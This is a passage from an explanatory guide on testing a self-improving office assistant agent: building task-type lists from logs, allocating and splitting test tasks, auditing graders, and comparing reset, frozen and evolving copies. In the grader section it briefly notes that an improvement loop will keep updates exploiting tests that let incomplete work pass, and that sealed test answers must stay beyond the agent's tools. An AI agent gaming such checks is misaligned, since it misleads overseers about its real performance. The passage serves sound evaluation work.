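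An owner without logs could use public collections of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two of them. WildChat, which researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI models, contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from Chatbot Arena, contained more attempts to test a model's limits. Both are useful for trying out the grouping method, but the share of each task type in them is a poor guide to its share in office work.

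### What the logs lack

Product specifications supply some of the missing task types. The owner can go through every tool and permission the assistant has and check that at least one task type needs it. If the assistant can delete a shared calendar, the list needs a task type that includes deletion, even if nobody has asked to delete one yet.

Occupational task lists can show work that doesn't appear in the assistant's logs. O*NET, a US government database, describes occupations by their tasks. The assistant's owner can look up the jobs in the office, mark the tasks that the assistant is supposed to support, and compare them with the logs. If a task is missing from the logs, staff may be doing it without help, or they may not know that the assistant can do it.

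Job titles don't reliably predict what people ask an agent to do. In Anthropic's June report, managers made up 23 percent of survey respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for tasks other than management.

The tasks people request most often are also not always the ones that matter most to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions. Yet the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

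Complaints to the support desk are a good source of task types that the assistant handles badly, and they often describe the consequences. The tester can search separately for abandoned requests by looking for sessions in which a user rephrased the same request several times, stopped halfway or finished the job by hand. This search only finds tasks that users tried, and users may stop sending requests that fail.

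People who know the work have to supply most of the rare, high-stakes cases. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. The finance team might name a payroll spreadsheet with a wrong formula, and the travel desk might name an employee stranded during an emergency. These cases belong on the list even if their recorded share is zero. For unfamiliar occupations, one starting point is *How are AI agents used?*, which uses O*NET's classification to sort agent tools into those for high-stakes and low-stakes tasks.

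### Characteristics other than topic

Two requests with the same topic can still test different abilities. The tester should record at least these characteristics:

| Characteristic | What to record | Examples for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Systems the task requires | Calendar alone, or calendar and airline site |
| Number of steps | Actions needed to finish | Cancelling one meeting, or moving a week of them |
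| Difficulty | Time an experienced person would need | A two-line reply, or a negotiated contract summary |
| Language | Language of the request and of the documents | An English request about a Polish invoice |
| Environment | Application, version and permissions | A private spreadsheet, or a locked shared one |
| Cost of error | Harm done, and whether anyone can undo it | A bad draft, or a wrong payment |

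The published data show that tasks on one topic can vary widely. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3 percent of exchanges in Codex used at least one outside tool, so even a product built for agents handled many requests without one. The median blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation in Claude's chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in the coding agent Claude Code. A test that covered only one of these settings would miss how the assistant behaves in the other.

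Difficulty varies just as widely. Codex's "code implementation" category includes both one-line changes and complete applications. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent in May 2026. These figures come from a 0.1 percent sample of individual accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The first message in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be estimated at over an hour, so a sample of single messages from the logs would contain too many small follow-ups.

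Defining a task type for every combination of characteristics would produce an unmanageable list. Five task types, two lengths, three levels of difficulty, four languages, two environments and two levels of cost give 480 combinations, so a log of 1,000 requests would average about two per combination. It is more practical to define the types by outcome and required tools, then attach the other characteristics to each request as labels. If a label proves to have a large effect on success, it can become the basis for a new type.

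### How fine the types should be

Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum rather than separate clusters, so whoever lists the task types has to choose where to divide them and how broad to make each one.

Task types that are too broad can hide damage, as with the category of GAIA2 tasks that the replay missed, but if they are too narrow, each has too few requests to measure a success rate. A reasonable compromise is to use two levels of task types, as in the Codex study, with a few broad types for reporting and narrower ones for choosing test tasks.

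A draft list should pass two checks, and the easier one is whether different people apply it in the same way. Suppose two people label the same 200 requests to the office assistant and agree on 170, or 85 percent. Much of that could be luck, because meetings are so common. If both assigned labels at random in proportion to the traffic, they would agree on 41.8 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

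κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But overall kappa can be high even when labellers often disagree about rare types. If each person labels six requests as travel and they agree on only three, overall agreement falls by just 3 points. The labellers should therefore label equal numbers of requests from each draft type, and the tester should calculate agreement for each type separately.

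If labelers disagree about a request's type, the definition probably needs a rule for borderline cases. *AgentHabit* (2026) provides a model for such rules, although it classifies agents' behavior rather than users' requests. It derives 23 characteristics from 408 trajectories and gives each one a rule that specifies which evidence determines the label and, where necessary, what takes precedence. It then checks whether the labels are consistent on new tasks. For an office assistant, a rule might be that a request to book both a meeting and a flight counts as two requests. If two types are still hard to tell apart with a rule, the tester can merge them.

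The other check is whether success rates vary widely within a type. The assistant's 40 percent success rate at rebooking travel could be an average of 70 percent on direct flights and 10 percent on connections, if the two are equally common. An update could then make the assistant much worse at direct flights, and the tester could miss it because the overall rate mostly reflects the mix of requests. If the assistant succeeded on seven of ten direct flights and one of ten connections, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But a tester who tried ten ways of splitting travel would have a fair chance of finding one such gap by luck, so a new split should be confirmed on fresh requests.

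Two task types should not be merged just because the agent has the same success rate on both. If an agent succeeds at 40 percent of flight bookings and 40 percent of train bookings but needs different booking sites for them, the two types should remain separate because an update to one tool could harm only one of them.

### Estimating what is still missing

Even a careful list will lack some types that users request, and the logs can show how much traffic those types make up. The Good–Turing estimate, which bears the names of the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is simple:

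chance that the next request is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the log, and n is the number of requests. If 18 types on a detailed list for the office assistant appear exactly once in 1,000 requests, the estimate is 1.8 percent, or about two of the next 100 requests.

The formula works because types seen once are a sign of others that narrowly failed to appear. Multiplying each type's share pₖ by its chance of being absent from n requests, and adding up the results, gives the expected share of requests that belong to unseen types:

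Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ

Suppose a tester samples n requests independently, and type k makes up a share pₖ of all requests. The expected share of requests whose type is missing from the sample is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. The tester can therefore estimate the missing share by counting the types seen exactly once and dividing by n, without knowing any pₖ.

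The estimate is only approximate with so few types. Its standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 6, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.7 to 2.9 percent. The estimate also does not give the number of missing types. A type with a 0.3 percent share has only a 5 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 requests, so most missing types must be rarer than that. If they account for 1.8 percent of requests, there are probably more than six of them.

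The tester must calculate N₁ before removing small groups. If the software has already discarded every group with fewer than 50 requests, no type appears only once, and the formula gives a misleading zero. Clustering errors also affect the estimate. A meeting request with an odd summary can look like a new type and raise it, while a unique request that k-means has placed in a large group lowers it. Someone should therefore read the requests that appear to be the only ones of their type. The estimate also has to use the same level of detail as the final list, because dividing requests into finer types leaves more types that appear only once.

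The estimate assumes that requests are independent and keep coming from the same source. If one employee sends five requests of a new type in an afternoon, that type no longer counts as seen once, although only one person has asked for it. A log from May would contain few tax questions, so it would underestimate how many new types appear in April. If the assistant opens to the legal department next month, the 1.8 percent applies only to existing users.

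## Building the test set

With a list of task types in hand, the tester must decide how many test tasks each type gets. Suppose the owner of the office assistant can afford 500 tasks in the held-out set. If n is the budget, K the number of types and pₖ again the traffic share of type k, three common rules are:

Proportional allocation: nₖ = n × pₖ

Equal allocation: nₖ = n / K

Neyman allocation: nₖ = n × pₖσₖ / Σⱼ pⱼσⱼ

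Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the results within type k. For pass-or-fail tasks, it equals √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)), which is largest when the success rate sₖ is 50 percent. Neyman allocation therefore gives more tasks to types that are common or whose results vary a lot.

| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meetings | 300 | 100 | 259 |
| Email | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Documents | 60 | 100 | 69 |
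| Spreadsheets | 25 | 100 | 36 |
| Travel | 15 | 100 | 21 |
| Standard error, traffic-weighted mean (points) | 1.58 | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Standard error, balanced mean (points) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Standard error, success rate on travel (points) | 12.6 | 4.9 | 10.7 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. Neyman allocation gives the most precise traffic-weighted mean, but here it is only very slightly more precise than proportional allocation, and both leave the travel figure almost useless.

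*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both rules by minimising Σₖ aₖ/nₖ for a fixed total number of tasks. The minimum occurs when nₖ is proportional to √aₖ. Setting aₖ = pₖ² gives proportional allocation, which requires no assumption about how much results vary. Setting aₖ = pₖ²σₖ² gives Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of the traffic-weighted mean.

The same solution works for the balanced mean. Every type then has the same weight, so nₖ should be proportional to σₖ alone. This gives 72 tasks to meetings, 96 each to email and documents, and 118 each to spreadsheets and travel. The standard error of the balanced mean is 1.86 points with this allocation and 1.89 with equal allocation, so equal allocation is a good default for a test meant to detect collapse.

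Neyman allocation also requires the tester to know σₖ before running the test. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning it from results as they come in. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from how often a smaller model agrees with itself over ten answers. This method reduced the squared error by up to 28 percent compared with random sampling. However, it groups questions by similar uncertainty, not by task type. It also adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation, and since the estimates themselves can't exceed 0.5, the result never differs much from proportional allocation. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than the paper's baseline when the estimates were poor, but not when they were better.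 Good estimates are harder to get for a self-improving agent, because each update can change the success rates on which the allocation depends.

With equal allocation, the owner can still compute both the balanced mean and the traffic-weighted mean from the same results. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a traffic-weighted score for a benchmark built from real sessions with OpenClaw, an agent used mostly by developers. The benchmark samples common categories in proportion to use and guarantees each rare category a minimum number of tasks. That compromise suits a longer list of categories, where equal allocation would leave too few tasks in each category.

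### How many tasks it takes to detect a fall

Suppose an update reduces success on one task type from 80 to 70 percent. If the tester runs the old and new versions on separate random samples, the number of tasks that each version needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. With s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 0.7, the result is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 tasks per version. Detecting a fall half as large, from 80 to 75 percent, would take about 1,090 tasks per version.

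The budget of 500 tasks looks small compared with these figures. With 100 tasks for the type, the test has only a 38 percent chance of detecting the 10-point fall. With the 15 travel tasks from the proportional allocation, the test could reliably detect a fall only if success on travel dropped from 40 percent almost to zero.

A random sample would need about 29,000 logged requests to contain 290 examples of a type that makes up 1 percent of requests. An office that sends 200 requests per working day would take about seven months to produce that many requests. The tester therefore has to sample rare types on purpose, by searching the whole log for them and creating more tasks where the log has too few. The search is cheap, since classifying 29,000 short conversations would cost about $14 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio. Turning the requests into tasks that can run and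 be scored is much more expensive.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

The tester can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for any version, and when each version gets its own sample, chance differences in difficulty add noise to the comparison. With shared tasks, only those on which the versions differ affect the estimated change. If the update breaks a share b of the tasks and fixes a share c, the fall is d = b − c, and the number of tasks needed is about

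n = 7.85 × (b + c − d²) / d²

| Tasks the update breaks | Tasks it fixes | Fall | Tasks needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 14% | 10 points | 290 |
| 14% | 4% | 10 points | 133 |
| 11% | 1% | 10 points | 86 |

The first row shows the case where the two versions' results are unrelated, so testing both on the same tasks doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. In the last row, 100 tasks per type are enough. An update that affects few requests, such as a single new skill, should come closer to the last row than a change to the weights would. However, even without an update, an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, which adds to both b and c.

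### Logged requests and expert-written tasks

Logged requests are the best source for common types because they have the wording, missing details and untidy files of real work, but turning them into test tasks takes work. For each task, Lv and colleagues rebuild the files and software that the agent had at the start, rewrite the request so that it stands alone, remove private information, and write a program that checks the result. Of 40,713 cleaned sessions, only 5,260 passed their checks on quality and on whether a program could score them, and the final release has 281 tasks. If 13 percent of the office assistant's requests were also usable, finding 290 usable examples of a type that makes up 1 percent of requests would take about 225,000 logged requests.

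This filtering can distort the test. Lv and colleagues found that their release had a similar mix of task types, conversation lengths and tool use to the full set of sessions, but they also removed tasks that call for subjective judgement. In a test set drawn from office work, the same rule would remove much of the email drafting and keep the spreadsheet tasks.

A new assistant has no log of user requests, but its owner can ask future users what they need. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) surveyed students at a Warsaw university before launching a chatbot there and collected 322 distinct questions from 89 people.

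Experts can fill the gaps in the log and specify what a correct result looks like. The main constraint is their time. If the travel desk needs two hours to write and check each task, 100 tasks take five working weeks. Experts also cover only the tasks they think of. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), test writers who start with a written scenario end up testing an arbitrary selection of tool combinations because they never look at the full range.

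Public benchmarks also supply expert-written tasks, but few of them resemble office work. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports on a study that compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, against the US labour market and found that the benchmarks concentrate heavily on programming.

### Templates and tasks written by models

A template is a task with blanks, such as "Rebook [traveller] after [disruption], within [fare limit]". A program uses a random seed to fill the blanks, so the same seed always produces the same task. The tester can also set the difficulty, for example by requiring a connection or hiding the cheapest fare behind a restriction. SelfImprove-Bench generates new game instances in a similar way. Once the tester has written the template, the simulated booking site and the checker, generating more tasks takes almost no work.

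Those additional tasks contain less information than their number suggests, because an agent that fails one variant will often fail the others. If each template has m variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n tasks are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred travel tasks from 20 templates with five variants each, and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 33. More templates help more than more seeds.

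Keren and colleagues generate more varied structures by starting from the tools. Their system, TASTE, samples sequences of tool names, has a language model judge which ones could occur in a realistic scenario, and adjusts its sampling accordingly. It then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and picks one from each group. A model writes a user request and database records to fit each chosen sequence. Finally, the system can make a task harder by making the user less clear or adding decoys, such as a suitable flight with no seats left.

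TASTE produced 278 customer service tasks for $725, or about $2.60 each. In the airline and retail tests, the final rewriting step reduced agents' success rates by 36 to 55 percent when the better of two models did it. The tasks are therefore useful for separating strong agents from weak ones, but the scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed with ordinary customers.

Having a language model write tasks directly is the cheapest option, but the model tends to repeat common patterns. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of airline tools and compared them with 100 from TASTE of the same lengths. Luna's contained 56 distinct sequences and TASTE's 68. The gap was wider for short runs of tools within the sequences, where 49 percent of Luna's were distinct, compared with 84 percent of TASTE's. This comparison covers one model and one domain, and the researchers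 did not check whether the sequences were plausible or turn them into full tasks. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) found a stronger effect with complete tasks. By its automatic measure, 50 tasks from an ordinary prompt amounted to about eight distinct useful ones, and a method for increasing variety raised this to about 12.

Task generators can avoid repetition. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) had a model rewrite command-line tasks over 15 rounds using five kinds of change. The mix stayed almost perfectly even, although later tasks became somewhat more alike. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) kept its tasks from clustering on popular software functions by choosing rarely used functions more often. Each method produced variety in the feature its designers had chosen to control.

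Generated tasks can be varied on one dimension and still be unrealistic on others, as happened with the Warsaw chatbot. Kucia and Gawlik compared the students' questions with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's documents. The generated questions were spread more evenly over topics, but none concerned the academic calendar, the subject of 7.5 percent of the students' questions. The generated questions were also more than twice as long on average, and the documents always contained an answer to them. For 49 percent of the students' questions, no single document contained an answer, often because the answer depended on live data or personal circumstances.

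The chatbot's search system found the right document among its first five results for 82 to 90 percent of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53 to 55 percent of the students' questions that had a right document. The configuration that did best on generated questions had no advantage on real ones and took eight times as long as the fastest. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), generated queries instead made search look worse than it was. They suggested that over 90 percent of requests needed a language model's help to find the right article, but only 27.8 percent of real queries did. A tester therefore can't correct scores on generated tasks by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

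Generated tasks may also leave out kinds of work that are hard to describe in text. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that tasks written by language models were less social, less physical and more abstract than tasks written by people. A generated test for an office assistant might therefore have too few social tasks, such as persuading two colleagues to swap meeting rooms.

For the office assistant, the log can supply most of the meeting, email and document tasks. For spreadsheet and travel tasks, the tester could start with every usable request in the log, add cases from the finance team and the travel desk, and then generate more from templates based on those requests and cases. The tester should label each task with its source. If the success rate for travel falls only on the generated tasks, the tester should check the template for a fault before blaming the update.

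### Keeping related tasks on the same side

Next, the tester divides the tasks into the search, validation and held-out sets. The tester should not split them at random when many are variants of the same template. The hundred travel tasks, for example, come from 20 templates. If a random half of them went into the held-out set, about 94 percent of that half would share a template with at least one task in the search or validation set. The assistant could then score well by remembering what worked on the similar task.

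Tasks should be split by family, meaning all tasks that share a template, an original request, a document or a chain of follow-up messages. Software can find likely near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, but a person or a model should check them, since two requests with similar wording may need different work.

Test tasks can also be too different from the practice tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, uses tasks that are distinct but related, because nearly identical tasks reward memorisation and unrelated ones give the agent no chance to apply its experience.

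Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how to build such a split in *EvoAgentBench*. They began with 2,605 tasks from four benchmarks covering web research, programming problems, software repair and knowledge work. Three language models attempted each task four times. Another model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote down the abilities that explained the difference, each with a procedure and when it applies. For example, one programming task required counting the rotations of a very long string. The agent's method was correct but too slow, so the ability recorded was using a faster matching algorithm.

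This produced 7,326 descriptions, many of which described the same ability. The researchers used embeddings to find pairs that might match, and three models judged each pair. If the models did not all agree that a pair matched, a human expert decided. This left 170 abilities. The researchers then linked every two tasks that shared an ability, and an algorithm divided the tasks into 56 clusters whose tasks had many links to each other. They chose 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks from these clusters. Each test task had to share an ability with a training task in its own cluster.

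An earlier version, on the project page for EverMind's *EvoAgentBench*, grouped tasks more simply, for example by occupation for knowledge work and by code repository for software repair. Grouping by ability is better for measuring transfer, because two accountants' tasks may share only the job title, while an accountant and a travel agent may both need to reconcile two lists.

This design rules out a lack of relevant practice as the cause of a failure. When Gao, Hu and colleagues gave agents skills written from the training tasks and matched to each test task's cluster, success rose in all 24 combinations of model, harness and domain. Three automatic methods for learning from the same training tasks each lowered success in at least one combination. In the worst case, success on software repair fell from 45.8 to 9.5 percent. However, the scores are not estimates of performance on ordinary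 tasks, because the researchers preferred test tasks that left room for improvement.

EvoAgentBench puts part of every cluster on each side, so it does not show what happens to work the agent never practises. A test for collapse also needs some whole task types that appear in neither the search set nor the validation set. For example, a copy of the office assistant could go through the improvement loop without any requests to cancel hotel bookings and then be tested on 100 of them. The tester would also have to remove these requests from the live traffic the copy learns from. Even then the separation would be incomplete, because cancelling a hotel and cancelling a meeting share some steps. In EvoAgentBench's web research tasks, where the links are densest, the average task shares an ability with 231 of the 571 others, so no division could make the two sides completely unrelated.

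The held-out set should be large, because it has to measure changes for each task type. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), for example, divided 89 command-line tasks into 18 for training, 18 for validation and 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

Finally, one set should stay sealed most of the time. Regular held-out results influence developers even if the loop never sees them, since a developer who reads that travel scores have fallen will work on travel. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), the agent attempts the test tasks only at the end, once with its final skills and once without any. An agent that keeps updating has no final version, so its owner needs a schedule, such as opening the sealed set twice a year and reporting only the success rate for each task type. The tasks, answers and checkers must also be kept where the agent's tools can't reach them. EverMind enforces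 this separation in software rather than relying on people to follow a rule.

### Checking the graders

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) shows that graders and task descriptions can have many faults even after careful preparation. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark's release. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

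In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description did not mention, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

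OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16 percent of the 500, which is still enough to matter. If a fifth of the tasks for one type reject every solution, a true fall in the success rate from 80 to 70 percent appears as a fall from 64 to 56 percent, and detecting it with separate samples takes about 585 tasks per version instead of 290.

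The audit also found that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from some of the problems, so those problems must have been in its training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken.

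Some of those tasks had tests that let incomplete repairs pass. These faults are especially dangerous for a self-improving agent because the loop will keep updates that exploit them. An audit that starts from failures tends to miss these faults, so the tester should also sample and review an equal number of passes from every task type.

Much of the checking can happen before any agent runs. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) attach an example solution and three failure cases to each generated task, and keep the task only if its checker accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. They built the tasks for training, but the method works equally well for a test set. The SWE-bench audits are a reason to add a second correct solution that looks different from the first. For a travel task, the checker should accept either of two flights that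 meet the fare rules and reject a booking on either one under the wrong name.

The tester also has to check that each generated task has a solution. TASTE gives another agent a shuffled and incomplete list of the correct tool calls and keeps the task only if that agent completes it. In a trial on airline and retail tasks of known quality, at least 97 percent of the tasks that passed this check were valid, but the check also rejected 25 percent of the valid airline tasks and 17 percent of the valid retail ones. Those losses are acceptable for generated tasks, but a person should review an expert's rare case before it is discarded.

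### Retiring and replacing tasks

Test tasks become less useful as software and users' work change and as answers leak. Lv and colleagues handle this by freezing each release of their benchmark and building the next one from later, non-overlapping sessions. Each release includes a record of how they selected its tasks and how far the mix of requests had shifted. This keeps the tasks current, but a difference in scores between two releases could come from the agent or from the tasks.

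The tester can separate the two by keeping a fixed core of tasks and replacing only the rest. For each type, 60 of the 100 tasks might stay the same for years, while ten of the other 40 change every quarter. The core should have the same mix of difficulty and sources as the full set. Long-term comparisons use only the core.

The tester should remove a task if its grader is faulty beyond repair, if the task or its answer has reached the agent's training data or memory, or if nobody could make the request any more, such as when the office has closed its old booking site. The agent's failure on a task is not enough reason to remove it, since removing hard tasks would raise the score without improving the agent. The tester also shouldn't remove a task just because every version passes it. Such tasks add little to a benchmark that ranks the strongest models, but in a test for collapse they can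 reveal that the agent has lost a skill.

Replacement tasks should come from the same task type and have similar difficulty. Before switching, the tester should run the same version of the agent on the old and new tasks. If the agent solves four of the ten outgoing travel tasks and five of the ten incoming ones, the travel score will rise by one point on the day of the change. The tester should record that point so that nobody credits it to an update. When a faulty grader in the core can be repaired, the tester should also use the repaired grader to rescore the saved results of earlier versions of the agent.

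The core can also leak, which the tester can detect by comparing results on it with results on newer tasks. If success on travel tasks rises by 15 points in the core but stays level on new travel tasks of similar difficulty, the assistant has probably learned the core tasks themselves. The tester should then start a new core and run the last few saved versions of the assistant on it, so that there is no gap in the record.

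## Running the test and reading scores by task type

To isolate the effect of the agent's updates to itself, the tester has to compare copies of the agent that differ only in what they keep from one task to the next. Running the agent today and again in three months would not isolate that effect, because by then the agent will also have collected files, its language model may have changed, and an airline may have redesigned its booking site.

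### Three copies of the same agent

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents under three conditions. It gives an agent streams of related tasks, where a later task may depend on a rule or file from an earlier one.

| Condition | Files from earlier tasks | Memory, skills and harness | Updates after each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Erased | Returned to the starting state | Off |
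| Frozen | Kept | Kept | Off |
| Evolving | Kept | Kept | On, if the agent has an update procedure |

The score of the Frozen copy (the frozen control) minus the Reset score shows what the agent gains from keeping its state, meaning its files, context and memory. The Evolving score minus the Frozen score shows what it gains from updates.

Without that control, testers can credit updates with gains that came from keeping files. On tasks about facts, preferences and rules, the agent OpenCode, with GPT-6.1 Terra as its model, scored 45.3 out of 100 under Reset, 81.7 under Frozen and 87.0 under Evolving. A tester who compared only Reset and Evolving would credit updates with 41.7 points, although 36.4 came from keeping state. In one recorded task, an agent had to write an executive summary about a product recall and at first delivered nothing. On its second attempt, it read files it had produced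 in five earlier tasks and wrote the summary from them. A frozen copy with the same files could have done the same.

Keeping state did not help everywhere. On tasks that required code, data analysis or customer service, it changed the scores of three of the five agents by less than half a point.

For the office assistant, the updating copy is the live assistant, and the frozen control is a copy saved at the start of the quarter, with access to the same office files. Both should take the same 500 held-out tasks over the same days, so that a change to an outside website affects both. The tester should restore the live assistant's saved state after every test task. Otherwise the assistant would learn from the test, and the tasks would no longer be held out.

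### Equal attempts and equal computation

Both copies need the same number of attempts, step limit and budget. In EvoLink-Bench, an agent may submit up to three answers to a task and receives feedback after each failure. Agents using two of the benchmark's three models passed 59.7 and 68.5 percent of tasks on the first submission, and later submissions added 6.7 and 6.0 points. If the updating copy could retry and the frozen copy could not, the updating copy would therefore score six or seven points higher without having learned anything. The bias can be larger for a difficult task type. If the assistant's attempts at travel tasks were independent and a reliable checker stopped it after a success, a second attempt would raise its success rate from 40 to 64 percent.

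Agents given the same limits may not use them equally. With one model, an agent called Prime Agent stopped before using all three submissions on 29 percent of its tasks, even though it had not passed them. The tester should record the attempts, model calls and running time for each task type. If an update makes the assistant work twice as long on travel tasks, a fair comparison also needs a frozen copy with twice the budget.

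The score should come from the last submission, since that is what the user would receive. Retries can make an answer worse. On one programming task, an agent's score fell from 0.4 to 0.275 on its second submission, then rose to 1 on its third.

The tester also has to confirm that the updating copy made updates. Chen and colleagues compared a digital fingerprint of each agent's saved memory, skills and harness before and after each task. The agent Hermes had an update procedure, but its fingerprint never changed in the records they checked. Prime Agent's fingerprint changed after 119 of 123 tasks with at least one failed submission under one model, and after 130 of 133 under another. A changed fingerprint shows only that the agent saved something. The tester can learn whether a saved lesson helps by running the same tasks with and without it. Chen and colleagues recommend this test but did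 not carry it out.

### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Two identical copies of a self-improving agent can end up different, because a lucky early success can become a lesson that affects hundreds of later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by repeating experiments with two established memory methods: Agent Workflow Memory, which saves short procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from both successes and failures.

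The main test was WebArena, whose 812 tasks cover six kinds of work on copies of websites. The researchers ran each method on the tasks three times in the benchmark's usual order and three times in each of two shuffled orders. They then repeated part of the experiment with two other models. The table shows average success rates for ReasoningBank.

| Model | No memory | Usual order | Shuffled order |
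|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% and 50.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |

ReasoningBank reported a rise from 46.7 to 53.9 percent with Gemini-2.5-Pro, a gain of 7.2 points. In the new experiment with the same model, the gain was 2 points when the tasks were in their usual order, and there was a loss of 1 point when they were shuffled. The comparison is not exact, because the original test used 684 of the tasks and a different harness.

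The 1.5-point gain with GPT-5-mini could also be luck. If memory had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear in about 23 percent of such experiments. Three more runs lowered that figure to 7 percent, which is still above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance.

Task order mattered because the usual order starts with easy tasks. In two of the three series that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75 percent of the first tasks and on less than 40 percent after task 150. A memory method therefore starts with many successes to learn from. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, ReasoningBank raised success from 53.9 to 59.3 percent in the usual order and reached only about 46 percent in both shuffled orders. But on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that requires interpreting images, ReasoningBank still scored 1.1 and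 1.5 points above the agent without memory after shuffling.

The saved lessons suggest how the effects of chance can build up. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance. This occasionally gave a correct answer, so the agent saved the method. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it used it later. Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer the scoring rules, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions. This raised success from 49.8 to 52.7 percent in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, but both results were below the 54.8 percent rate without memory.

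Identical runs also differed widely on individual task types. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and three benchmarks, memory increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is only moderate evidence that learning makes results less stable, because each spread comes from three runs, and the increase appeared in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. Either way, a gap of several points between single runs on one task type may be due to chance.

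How to repeat the test depends on what the owner wants to know. To judge whether the improvement loop is worth using, several copies must learn separately, preferably from tasks in different orders. The variance of the average result is then about

σ²(copies) / R + σ²(tasks) / n

R is the number of copies that learned separately, n is the number of test tasks, and the two σ² terms measure how much results vary between copies and between tasks. Adding test tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between tasks. If copies differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, a score from one copy is uncertain by about ±6 points, however many tasks it attempts. One run through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost about $25 without memory, so a few repeats are affordable.

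The owner doesn't need other copies of the assistant to judge whether this particular one has become worse at travel tasks. The live assistant has only one history, and the tester can run its saved version several times on the same held-out tasks.

When tasks depend on each other, the tester should keep them in order within a group and shuffle the groups. For example, an assistant can't correct a spreadsheet before someone has made it.

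### Five ways to summarise the scores

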